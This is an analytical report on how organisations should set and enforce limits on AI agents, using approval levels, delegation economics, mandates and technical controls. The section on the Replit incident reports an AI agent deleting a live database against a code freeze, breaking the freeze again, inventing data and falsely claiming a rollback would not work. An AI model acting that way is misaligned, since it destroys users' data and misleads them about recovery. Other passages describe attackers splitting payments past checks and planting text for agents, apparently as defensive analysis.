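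| Action | Consequence | Easy to undo? | Time to review? | Independent check | Adversarial exposure | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat payment of $300 | Low | No | Yes | Strong | Low, if the agent uses the firm's own records | Bounded discretion |
| Change of a supplier's bank details | High | Not once money has moved | Yes | Weak until someone phones the supplier | High | Advisory, or approval after the call |
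| Isolating a computer that is leaking data | Moderate | Yes, if the firm has tested restoration | No | Fairly strong, from network records | High | Bounded discretion, if the firm has tested restoration |
| Dismissing an employee | High | No | Yes | Weak | Varies | Advisory |

Suppose the wholesaler pays a cleaning firm $300 every month. Under Ghanem's rule, the payment misses only one condition for full autonomy, so it qualifies for bounded discretion. But it also fits level 2, because it is hard to undo and there is time to review it. Ghanem does not explain which row to follow when two apply. Since the levels are maximums, bounded discretion seems permissible, and the manager probably has better uses of time than reviewing a $300 payment. If the agent copies the account number from an emailed invoice, however, an attacker could redirect the money. The payment would then miss two conditions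 and need approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is stricter about payments than this table. It lists them among the irreversible actions for which firms might require approval.

Changing a supplier's bank details back takes seconds, but money that has gone to a fraudster in the meantime may be lost. The request also comes from outside, so the agent should only advise if it has nothing but an email to go on. Once someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file, a manager has good grounds to approve the change. A person should also be involved because the wholesaler's mandate lets the agent pay "suppliers on file", so whoever edits the file also changes what the agent may do.

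Suppose a computer is leaking data, most of which will be gone in three minutes, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to investigate. The ratio is then 0.2. Ghanem allows bounded discretion if the firm has tested automatic restoration, and otherwise requires approval. Requiring approval makes little sense here, because most of the data would be gone before the analyst approved isolating the computer. The firm would do better to test restoration in advance, or to let the agent throttle the connection for a limited time. Waghmare and Sufi's default is stricter, requiring an agent to ask before any action that affects a system's availability.

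A manager should decide whether to dismiss an employee, though an AI agent may gather the records. Reinstatement does not give back the lost months or reputation, no independent test can establish that a dismissal is fair, and there is usually plenty of time for a manager to decide. If the firm suspects the employee of stealing data, the urgent action is to suspend an account, which the firm can reverse and should classify separately.

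Ghanem supports all these verdicts with argument and reports no experiment. He presents some of his central claims as hypotheses, including that auditing a sample of bounded actions catches more errors than approving every action when volumes are high. He would abandon that hypothesis if the rate at which approvers catch errors stayed the same as their workload rose.

### Where the sorting can fail

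Actions that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a firm with 50 purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. The firm could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. When a supplier's price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy, every order passed its own check, yet the firm exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, the factor was 48. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent does not measure this risk, because the company judged each call in isolation.

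Splitting a large decision into small ones exploits the same weakness. Employees have long divided purchases to stay under a signing limit, and software can do it faster. In the simulation, an attacker moved $1.5 million past the individual checks by cutting it into orders below the cap. Mohammadi proposes a shared running budget, which adds up the likely unrecoverable loss before each order goes through. It kept the firm within its limit in every run of the main test and limited the attacker to $459,000, however finely he divided the orders. But it admitted just 14 per cent of the orders in the rush and turned away some the firm would have wanted. The budget works only if the estimates of loss are sound, and Mohammadi regards estimating those losses as the main unsolved problem.

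Someone also has to label each action, and a convenient label can let an action skip review. The software company Dayos, a case study in IMDA's framework, scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. Its agent handles 60 per cent of them alone, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent. The automated group includes password resets, which Dayos considers fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will not undo what the impostor has read. Dayos did not score requests on their exposure to attack. It also put "access requests" in the automated group and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, so whether the agent may act depends heavily on which label someone chooses. The case study reports a yearly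 saving of $121,000 on software licences but no error rate.

People disagree about labels even when they have no reason to cheat. Waghmare and Sufi compared their classification of 481 tools with the safety hints supplied by the tools' makers, and the two differed for 118 tools. In 61 of these cases, the difference determined whether a person had to approve the action. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original classification, and most of the rest were stricter. He mostly approved the AI's suggestions in batches, so the review does not establish which labels were right.

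An agent should not label its own actions, since a compromised agent could describe a non-refundable payment as refundable. Mohammadi has separate software assign each action's type and treat anything it does not recognise as the most expensive type that could fit. IMDA similarly recommends refusing an action when no policy covers it or no approver is available. Refusal is a sensible default for payments, but refusing to isolate a leaking computer may let the leak continue.

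Whether an action should need approval may depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent that has read company data could leak it in the address of a web page it visits. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rule that required approval for changes would have paused the harmful action in 18 of 29 attacks. A rule that also covered web visits after the agent had read data would have paused it in all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But under either rule, about 85 per cent of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have stopped at least once for approval.

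Ghanem leaves the accountable owner to decide what counts as "high" or "low". A $300 loss matters far more to a market stall than to a wholesaler, so no single figure would work for every firm. But two firms can then follow the same rule and reach different levels, and an owner who wants faster decisions can get them by rating the consequences lower.

### How software developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied how people make these judgements about their own work. They emailed 8,000 developers at Microsoft, received 1,193 responses and kept 448 after removing incomplete, careless or uninformative ones. The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. Three AI models from different companies placed these 1,535 answers on a five-level scale by majority vote.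 Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models.

In 74 per cent of the answers, AI could at most do the work and wait for a developer to approve it. Another 10 per cent let AI decide unless the developer stopped it, and 16 per cent accepted full automation.

Choudhuri and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with developers' willingness to let AI *act*, by producing work instead of only suggesting it, and, separately, to let AI *decide*, by going ahead without a required sign-off. The table gives odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each factor. A value above 1 means that developers were more willing when the factor was higher, and a dash means that there was no statistically significant link.

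| Factor | Letting AI act | Letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling accountable for the task | 0.82 | – |
| Identifying with the task | – | 0.78 |
| Finding the task demanding | – | 1.20 |
| Experience with AI | – | 1.29 |
| Tolerance for risk | – | 1.46 |

These effects are modest. For a developer with a 26 per cent chance of letting AI decide, an odds ratio of 1.46 raises the chance to about 34 per cent, and an odds ratio of 0.78 lowers it to about 22 per cent.

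The type of work mattered more. Compared with writing code, the odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 0.33 times as high for work such as mentoring and communication, 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 1.67 times as high for testing, review and security. Some of this fits Ghanem's criteria, as the developers saw design mistakes as hard to reverse, whereas testing has checking built into it.

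The personal factors are a weaker guide to which actions need approval, because enjoying a task, being overworked or being comfortable with risk does not change what happens if the AI is wrong. The study measured developers' willingness to give up sign-off at one company that is keen on AI, and it did not test whether they drew the line in the right place. Still, the result for demanding tasks is a reason not to let whoever is doing the work decide which actions can skip approval. People with the heaviest load may be the most willing to give up their sign-off, even when the action is no easier to undo.

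## Calculating how wide the limits should be

Ghanem's levels determine whether an agent may act within limits, but not how wide those limits should be. The wholesaler's $10,000 limit was just a round number. Economists have studied this question since Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, and their basic model is simple enough to work through by hand.

In the model, a principal relies on an agent who, unlike her, knows the right action but prefers one that is too high by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias. She cannot pay the agent to behave differently, so she can only decide beforehand which actions to permit. Holmström concentrated on unbroken ranges of actions. In 1991 Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano let the principal permit any set of actions, including sets with gaps, and found that in the standard case an unbroken range was still best. If the agent prefers actions that are too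 high, only the top of the range matters, so the range amounts to a cap. Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, notes that economists have used this result to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings and maximum tariffs.

Suppose the wholesaler's payment agent also settles disputed bills. The right settlement is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $10,000, and it depends on delivery records and old emails that the agent has read but the manager hasn't. The firm told the agent to keep suppliers content, so the agent pays $2,000 too much. On a scale where $10,000 is 1, this overpayment, *b*, is 0.2. The loss is the square of the error, so a $2,000 error gives a loss of 0.04 and a $4,000 error gives a loss four times as large.

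The manager doesn't just subtract $2,000 from every payment because the theory assumes an agent that would expect the deduction and ask for more, as human subordinates often do. If a payment program has a fixed bias and doesn't react to the rules, correcting the bias is better than capping the payments. The model fits an AI agent only as far as the agent adapts its behaviour to get the result it prefers.

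### Deriving the best cap

With full discretion, the agent overpays by *b* on every bill and the loss is *b*². With no discretion, the manager fixes one amount for all bills. Her best choice is the midpoint, $5,000, and the loss is the variance of the right amount, 1/12.

With a cap *c*, the agent pays *x* + *b* on a bill whose right amount is *x*, unless that exceeds the cap, in which case it pays *c*. The cap therefore binds when *x* is above *c* − *b*. The expected loss is

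L(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

The first term covers the bills that the cap does not affect. The second is the integral of (*c* − *x*)² over the rest. As the cap rises, the loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. Substituting this value gives a loss of *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Loss at *b* = 0.2 | Same loss as a constant error of | Loss at *b* = 0.5 |
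|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | *b*² | 0.040 | $2,000 | 0.250 |
| Cap at 1 − *b* | *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ | 0.029 | $1,713 | 0.083 |
| One fixed amount | 1/12 | 0.083 | $2,887 | 0.083 |

For the payment agent, the best cap is $8,000. It lets the agent overpay by the full $2,000 on bills up to $6,000. Between $6,000 and $8,000 it reduces the overpayment, and above $8,000 it makes the agent pay too little, by as much as $2,000 on a $10,000 bill. Because even the best cap causes some underpayment, an auditor who finds some underpaid suppliers has not shown that the cap is too low.

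A better test is for the firm to audit a sample of cases in which the agent paid exactly the limit and work out what it should have paid. If the average is well above the limit, the limit is probably too tight. This works because the best limit equals the average value of the bills on which it binds. In the example, those bills are worth between $6,000 and $10,000 and average $8,000, which is the limit. The same is true for other distributions of bills.

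A larger bias calls for a lower cap. At *b* = 0.5 the cap is $5,000, and the agent would like to pay at least that much even on a worthless claim. It therefore pays $5,000 on every bill regardless of what it knows, so giving it discretion is no better than having the manager fix the amount herself.

### When asking costs time

The agent could also be allowed to ask the manager, who we assume can always establish the right amount when asked. Each question causes a delay that does harm *d*, measured in the same units as the squared error, so asking about every bill gives a loss of *d* per bill. This is better than using the cap without questions if *d* is below 0.029, the harm done by a $1,713 error, and worse if *d* is above it.

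If each hour of waiting causes a loss of 0.01, asking the manager is worthwhile only if she answers within about two hours and 56 minutes. She usually takes four hours, so the firm does better to let the agent pay up to $8,000 without asking her.

Pressure for speed raises *d*, which gives the firm a reason to ask less. It gives no reason to remove the cap, because *d* does not affect the loss under the cap or under full discretion. Software can compare a payment with a limit almost instantly, so removing the limit would save almost no time and would raise the loss from 0.029 to 0.040. This is consistent with Sohail and Haider's trials, in which their system kept its large speed advantage with the safety layers on.

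An organisation can also require its agents to ask only in some cases. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) model a principal who can pay for an audit that reveals the truth in selected cases. They prove that auditing every case is never best, however cheap the audit. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agent acts freely up to a limit, and above it may ask for an audit and receive the right amount if the case is strong enough. Many firms already give their divisions a budget that headquarters will raise if the manager documents the need, and some countries' deficit rules have similar clauses for emergencies.

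Small bills show most clearly why the agent should not ask about everything. If the agent pays one flat amount on every bill below *t*, the best flat amount is *t*/2 and the loss on those bills is *t*³/12. Asking about the others adds *d*(1 − *t*). The total is lowest at *t* = 2√*d*, where it is *d* − (4/3)*d*^1.5. This is the best rule of its kind as long as *d* is below *b*², which is 0.04 for the payment agent.

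| Manager's wait | Ask always | $8,000 cap, never ask | Cap with escape clause | Limit without asking | Share of bills that need a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.009 | $1,000 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.016 | $1,414 | 72% |
| 3 hours | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.023 | $1,732 | 65% |
| 5 hours | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.029 | $8,000 | None |

The combined rule beats both simple ones until the wait reaches four hours. At that point the best limit jumps from $2,000 to $8,000 and the questions stop. The jump comes partly from the uniform distribution, but it shows that a slightly longer wait can justify a large change in the rule. The table also treats the wait as fixed, though in practice it would shorten as fewer bills reached the manager.

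Halac and Yared find that when audits are moderately expensive, auditing only the middle range of cases can work better than either a plain cap or a cap with an escape clause. But the principal must then let the largest cases through unchecked and stand by amounts she knows are wrong. If she can't commit to that, a cap with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

### Advice and vetoes

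A manager in a hurry may rely on what the agent tells her without checking the records. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this with delegating the decision. He found that the manager does better to delegate, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

The manager knows that the payment agent is biased towards paying $2,000 too much, so she cannot take a precise figure from it at face value. The most informative message she can believe is whether the right amount is above or below $1,000. She then pays the average for that range, which is $5,500 or $500. If the right amount is exactly $1,000, the agent's preferred payment is $3,000, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The expected loss is 0.061, compared with 0.040 if she had let the agent pay whatever amount it chose. Approval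 based only on the agent's own summary can therefore be worse than no approval, even before counting the delay.

Full discretion is better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about $2,890, where the loss from full discretion is 1/12. A cap is better than both up to a bias of *b* = 0.5.

In many firms, the agent proposes a decision and the manager can only approve or veto it. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever the manager will approve, so the decision reflects less of what the agent knows. However, the principal in Dessein's theory has no information of her own, whereas a finance manager may recognise a forged invoice, so the result is not a general argument against vetoes.

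Other economists have found conditions under which vetoes work better. In the model in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the agent from low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. Mylovanov (2004) proved that a veto can achieve anything a more elaborate rule without payments could, provided that the principal chooses in advance what happens when she refuses and keeps almost no formal control over the agent's decisions. The second condition makes this arrangement very different from what most managers mean by a veto.

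A quality standard announced beforehand can also protect a principal who sees only one proposal. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, study an agent that examines several options and proposes one. If the principal commits to accepting anything above a well-chosen threshold, she can expect at least half the payoff she would get by examining the same options herself. She needs to know how many options the agent examined, but not its preferences. The result is relevant to planning tools like those in DASH-2, which could propose one solution out of hundreds. However, the guarantee holds only if she can judge the quality of the proposed plan, and half the payoff may not be enough.

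Limits can apply to advice as well as to actions. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider an adviser that is honest with a known probability and may otherwise be misaligned. They show that the decision-maker's best response is to take advice at face value while it leads to beliefs inside a "trust region". If the advice points further, the decision-maker should act as if it had led only to the edge of the region.

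### When the bias is uncertain

The example so far assumes the manager knows that the agent overpays by exactly $2,000, but in practice she would have to estimate the bias from audits. Her estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because an error of $1,000 in either direction raises the loss by less than a tenth. If she thinks the bias is $1,000 and sets the cap at $9,000, the loss rises from its minimum of 0.0293 to 0.0310. If she thinks it is $3,000 and sets the cap at $7,000, the loss rises to 0.0317.

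Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out the best cap when the principal knows only the odds of different upward biases. If the average bias is *m* and its variance is *v*, the cap should be

1 − √(*m*² + *v*)

The formula holds as long as no possible bias exceeds the resulting cap. With no variance, it reduces to 1 − *b*. If the payment agent's bias is equally likely to be $1,000 or $3,000, the average is still $2,000, but the best cap falls slightly to $7,764 and the loss rises to 0.033. If the bias is equally likely to be zero or $4,000, the cap falls to $7,172 and the loss rises to 0.044.

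Bergemann and colleagues prove that the manager cannot improve on a single cap for all agents by asking each agent how biased it is and setting its cap according to the answer. She would want to give a more biased agent a tighter cap, but that agent has the most to gain from claiming to be less biased.

A firm that has only just installed an agent may know neither the agent's preferences nor the odds of each possibility. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) therefore look for the rule with the best worst case over a broad class of possible preferences. For a single decision, an unbroken range of permitted actions is always among the best rules. But under this approach, uncertainty about the agent can justify more discretion, including permission for actions that would never be right for the principal. Whether a firm that doesn't know its agent well should tighten or loosen the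 limit therefore depends on which preferences it thinks possible, and on whether it has odds to average over or is guarding against the worst case.

An agent's bias may also change from case to case. If the agent overpays on small bills and underpays on large ones, a cap can only worsen the underpayment, and a floor can only worsen the overpayment. Melumad and Shibano show that forbidding a band of middling amounts can help. The agent then has to choose a lower payment for small bills and a higher one for large bills.

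### When nobody knows which cases will arise

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that all amounts are equally likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the best rule is not a cap. Suppose the payment agent prefers to pay $1,000 too much, and every bill should settle at either $4,000 or $9,000, with equal odds. The manager can permit only those two amounts. When the agent would like to pay $5,000, it picks $4,000, the nearer amount, and when it would like to pay $10,000, it picks $9,000, so every payment is right. The best cap, $9,000, would still let it pay $5,000 on the smaller bills. A list of permitted amounts can therefore work better than a spending limit when the right amounts fall into a few known groups.

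Jia's main result concerns a principal who knows the average case but not how cases are spread around it. If she judges each rule by its worst possible spread, drawing the cap at random and then announcing it beats every fixed cap, because no single spread of cases is bad for all the caps she might draw. (If she knew the spread, one of the caps in the lottery would do at least as well as the lottery.)

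*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that she does not even know the average and wants to keep the largest expected loss on any case as small as possible. Among fixed rules, full discretion is then best for a bias up to 0.5, and one fixed action is best above that. This still gives no reason to remove the payment agent's $8,000 cap, which allows errors of up to $2,000 in either direction. The largest loss is 0.04 under both the cap and full discretion, and the cap does better on average. Any lower cap would increase the largest loss.

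He and colleagues find that a lottery does better than any fixed rule. Their best rule always permits one default amount, forbids a band just above it, and sometimes permits a higher range whose ends are drawn at random. Without the forbidden band, the agent would choose slightly more than the default every time. At *b* = 0.5, the default is about $4,080 and the next permitted amount is at least $5,920. The largest loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, even though discretion was worth nothing at this bias in the uniform model. At *b* = 0.2, it falls only from 0.0400 to 0.0393. If the bias is uncertain too, the same rule is still best, provided the principal sets it for the largest bias she thinks possible.

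For an agent with a moderate bias, an improvement of 2 per cent hardly justifies a lottery, because the manager would have to explain to a supplier why the limit was lower on the day of its claim. Jia acknowledges that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, though banks have randomised credit limits in experiments.

### Several decisions under one total

For a firm that settles many bills, a more practical way to use what a heavily biased agent knows is to link the decisions under one rule. In Kleiner's model, with two decisions and a bias of at least 0.5 in each, separate limits leave the agent no useful discretion. The best linked rule fixes the total and lets the agent choose how to split it.

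Suppose the agent settles two disputed bills and must spend exactly $10,000 on the pair. It would like to overpay both suppliers, but it can pay one more only by paying the other less, so the two biases cancel and it gives more to the supplier that deserves more. The average loss per bill is 1/24, or 0.042, whatever the bias, which is half the loss from paying a fixed $5,000 on each. If the agent's bias is only 0.2, the fixed total does worse than the separate $8,000 caps, which lose 0.029. Kleiner finds that for biases below 0.5 the best linked rule is more complicated than any limit on the total.

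Frankel (2011) found in *Aligned Delegation* that budgets, quotas and rankings can also give a principal the best worst-case outcome when they delegate many decisions without knowing the agent's preferences. Under these rules, every type of agent acts as though it shared the principal's aims. However, fixing the total does not remove a bias towards one supplier, because the agent can still give that supplier a larger share.

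### Enforcement and rare disasters

The case for never removing the cap also assumes that enforcing it causes no losses. At a bias of *b* = 0.2, the cap is worth (4/3)*b*³, or about 0.011 per bill. If each hour of waiting loses 0.01, a cap that delayed every payment by more than 64 minutes would do more harm than good. A software check would take far less time, but a clerk comparing payments with a paper schedule might take that long. Halving the agent's bias divides the cap's value by eight. If routine overpayment were the only danger, even modest losses from enforcement would outweigh the benefit of capping an agent with hardly any bias.

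Routine overpayment is usually not the agent's only error. Suppose that on one bill in 1,000 the agent misplaces a decimal point and pays $100,000. Without a cap, that adds about 0.09 to the average loss per bill, more than twice the loss from routine overpayment. With the $8,000 cap, the same error adds less than 0.0002. This rare error makes the cap more than nine times as valuable, and would justify a cap even for an agent with no bias. Squared error may still understate the harm, because a firm that goes bankrupt on one payment cannot make up the loss on later ones.

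A limit can cause a disaster by preventing action. For example, a cap on how much medicine a hospital's purchasing agent may order could leave patients without treatment in an epidemic. A clause that allows the cap to be lifted quickly in an emergency would cost less than raising it for every ordinary order.

The model also assumes that the agent cannot get around the cap, for instance by splitting a large payment, as Mohammadi's simulated attacker did.

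## Writing the limits and enforcing them

Once an organisation has chosen its limits, it has to write them clearly enough that someone can be held accountable for them, and make sure the agent can't ignore them. A spending cap does little good if an agent can split a payment to stay under it, or if the cap is enforced only by a sentence in the agent's instructions.

### What goes into a mandate

A mandate should state its purpose, what the agent may do, what it may never do, how much it may do and how fast, when it must ask before acting, when the permission ends, and who answers for it. The wholesaler's finance manager might write the mandate below for the payment agent. On an ordinary day the firm pays about 300 invoices averaging $2,000, a total of $600,000.

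| Part | Wording | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid invoices correctly and on time. If the two conflict, correctness comes first. | Instructions only |
| Permitted | Pay suppliers on file when the invoice matches the order and the delivery note. Settle disputed bills. Hold any payment. | The payment system accepts no other requests |
| Forbidden | Add suppliers, change bank details, edit orders or delivery notes, change these limits. | The agent's login lacks these permissions |
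| Amount | $10,000 per invoice, $8,000 per disputed bill, $25,000 a day to any one supplier. | Payment system |
| Rate | 60 payments an hour, $900,000 a day. | Payment system, with a second daily limit at the bank |
| Ask first | Any payment over a limit. Bank details that changed in the past 30 days. A repeated invoice number. Any case these rules do not cover. No answer means no payment. | Payment system, except for the uncovered cases, which depend on instructions |
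| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or at once if the firm changes the AI model. | The login stops working |
| Owner | The finance manager, by name, and a named deputy. | Both sign |

The $8,000 limit on disputed bills comes from the earlier calculation of the best cap. The rate limits matter because the agent can make 120 payments an hour, enough to send out $1.2 million without any payment exceeding $10,000. Even $900,000 is a lot to lose in a day, so the limit per supplier probably protects better against fraud. A fraudster who gets one false account onto the supplier file can take at most $25,000 a day through the agent, however many invoices he splits it into. The clause on recent changes to bank details would have caught the $8,000 payment that the simpler mandate allowed.

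The mandate's purpose has to rank its aims. Otherwise, an agent with an invoice due today and no delivery note must guess whether paying on time matters more than confirming delivery. The expiry date makes somebody reread the mandate, including its spending limits. After ten years of 3 per cent inflation, an unrevised $10,000 limit buys only what about $7,400 bought at the start.

Before signing, the manager can test the draft limits on last month's invoices and count how many would have come to her. If 5 per cent of 300 daily invoices come to her, she has 15 to review, which takes 75 minutes at five minutes each. If 20 per cent do, she has 60, which takes five hours, and she will soon be approving them unread. She would then have to change the triggers or find another reviewer.

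### Mission command and lists of powers

Armies and accountants write mandates in nearly opposite ways. In mission command, which grew out of the Prussian army's reforms after Napoleon defeated it in 1806, a commander states an operation's purpose and the result wanted, and leaves the means to subordinates. They may depart from the plan when the situation changes, as long as they serve the commander's intent. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding as the first three conditions for this. Armies build all three through years of training together.

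Without them, the same words can produce quite different conduct. On the first day of the battle of Gettysburg in 1863, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee told Richard Ewell to take a hill if he found it practicable, but to avoid a general engagement. Ewell did not attack. Many historians think that Ewell's predecessor, Stonewall Jackson, who had died two months earlier, would have taken the order as an instruction to go ahead. A firm that replaces one AI model with another runs a similar risk, because the new model may act differently on the same instructions, so the payment agent's mandate ends when the model changes.

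A schedule of delegated authority lists who may do what, up to what sum, and reserves everything else for someone more senior. A US government contracting officer, for example, receives a written certificate stating the limits of their authority. An agreement made by an official without that authority does not bind the government unless a more senior official ratifies it, so suppliers have good reason to check. A bank, by contrast, will usually just carry out a properly authenticated payment order from an AI agent.

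Schedules work when the people writing them can foresee the cases. When they can't, the schedule either doesn't cover the case or permits something nobody wanted, as it did with the changed bank details. A schedule also tempts people to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. The standard example is splitting a purchase to stay under a signing limit.

*Accountable partial understanding* gives four reasons why delegating to software differs from delegating to a colleague. A colleague who signs something off is responsible for it by default, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation arranges it. Reviews and audits developed around the pace of human work, and agents produce more than they can handle. Outsiders can steer an agent by planting text in the documents it reads, which is easier than deceiving a trained employee. And people often admit that they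 don't know something, while AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds.

The last two reasons count heavily against using mission command alone. A subordinate who chooses the means has to notice when the plan no longer serves the intent, and say so. An attacker can also exploit an open-ended goal. If the agent's only instruction is to keep suppliers content, an email threatening to stop deliveries unless the firm pays into a new account today gives the agent a reason to pay.

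Misunderstood instructions can cause damage even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and finds that it has deleted the files. A human assistant would rarely make that mistake, because people share a lot of background knowledge that doesn't need to be written down.

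A list of powers alone wastes much of an agent's ability. A firm may want the agent to read old emails and weigh a disputed bill, and nobody can write a rule for every dispute. For most AI agents, then, it is sensible to set the boundary with a list of powers and guide choices inside it with a statement of intent. If a desktop assistant has permission to move files but not delete them, a misunderstanding leaves the user with misplaced files rather than deleted ones.

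### The Replit incident

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs software from requests in plain language. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. On the ninth day of the project he found that it had wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

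When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty result from the database. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation afterwards that has little to do with what produced the action. The agent also told him that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not recover the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

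Lemkin reported that the agent had earlier filled a database with about 4,000 invented people, although he had told it 11 times, in capital letters, not to make up data. After the deletion he tried to impose the freeze again, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze on such a platform.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application could not touch its live data. The company was also working on a staging environment, where developers can try changes before release, and a planning and discussion mode in which the agent would not change the code. Replit made the agent search the company's documentation, which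 Masad thought the agent had lacked, and he pointed out that users could restore a whole project from backup with one click.

Better documentation makes a mistake less likely, and backups reduce the damage. Only separating the development and live databases makes this mistake impossible for an agent in development, provided the agent has no other route to the live data. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, and however often he repeated it, the agent's login would still have allowed it to delete everything.

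### Limits that software enforces

An enforced limit works even if the agent misreads or disregards its instructions. IMDA recommends such limits wherever possible, such as blocking an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. Where an organisation has to rely on instructions, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

The most useful enforced limit is usually to give an AI system only the permissions its job needs. A coding assistant that already has the current software manuals may not need to search the web, and without web search it cannot read a malicious page there. Permissions are hard to restrict for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard, because they can do almost anything their user can. The wholesaler would do better to connect its agent to a payment service that accepts only three kinds of request than to give it a login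 to the bank's website.

A firm should also keep test and live systems apart, with different logins and, ideally, invented or copied data on the test side. An agent with only the test login can experiment freely there but cannot reach the live systems. If it holds both logins, only an instruction keeps it out of them. A separate process, with its own identity, should move finished work from test to live.

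Some actions should be impossible for the agent even with approval, because a hurried manager might approve them. For the payment agent these include changing its own limits, and the same reasoning would cover switching off the records of what it did. There should be few such prohibitions, because staff tend to find a way round any that block ordinary work, often by lending the agent a more powerful login.

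Fixed rules can check only what software can measure. They can compare an amount with $10,000, but cannot tell whether a delivery note is forged. Some firms therefore have a second AI model check the first one's actions, and how much that helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Ghanem gives a formula, based on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee, for flaws that one piece of software makes and another fails to catch. It carries over to payments. For a given invoice, let *b* be the chance that the agent attempts a forbidden payment and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. If the two err independently on any given invoice, the share of invoices on which a forbidden payment gets through is

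E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all invoices and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the same invoices are hard for both.

Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden payment on 1 per cent of invoices and the checker's average chance of missing one is 10 per cent. If the agent's attempts and the checker's misses are uncorrelated, 0.1 per cent of invoices result in a forbidden payment, which at 300 invoices a day is about one every three days. If all the attempts instead fall in the hardest tenth of invoices, where the checker's chance of missing one is 55 per cent, the figure rises to 0.55 per cent, or between one and two a day. The checker's average is still 10 per cent if its chance of missing one is 5 per cent on the other invoices. Two models from the same family, with much the same training data, are more likely to find the same invoices hard, while a rule that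 compares an amount with a limit does not share this difficulty.

Whoever sets the limits should then try to break them, as IMDA recommends. The wholesaler could submit three $9,000 invoices from one supplier on the same day in the test system. The first two should go through, and the third should stop because it takes the total past the $25,000 limit. A $10,001 invoice should stop at once, and so should a small one with new bank details.

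### What Singapore asks of organisations

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is the fullest official guidance on these matters. The country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA, which wrote it, has since revised it with comments from more than 60 companies. The framework has no penalties of its own. It asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, keep people accountable, put technical controls in place, and prepare the agent's users.

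IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity, which the organisation can verify cryptographically and trace to whoever supervises the agent. A central register should list all the identities and their permissions, so that the organisation can find and remove agents it no longer needs. The records should also show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person. Permissions should cover a specific task, expire after a set time or session, and stay with the agent that received them. The organisation should also state how to request more permissions.

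A person also should not be able to give an agent more authority than that person has. Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler may spend up to $2,000 and the payment agent may spend up to $10,000. If the clerk asks the agent to settle a $6,000 invoice, the system should apply the lower limit and refuse. Otherwise every clerk who can use the agent effectively has a $10,000 limit.

IMDA concedes that current identity systems handle some of this badly. Most are designed for a single user with fixed permissions, while an agent may serve several people with different rights or create further agents to help it. One of IMDA's rules also leaves a gap by allowing an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, as well as to a person or a department. Software cannot answer for anything in the sense used here, so the chain has to end with a person. A department is not much better unless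 somebody in it has agreed to answer for the agent.

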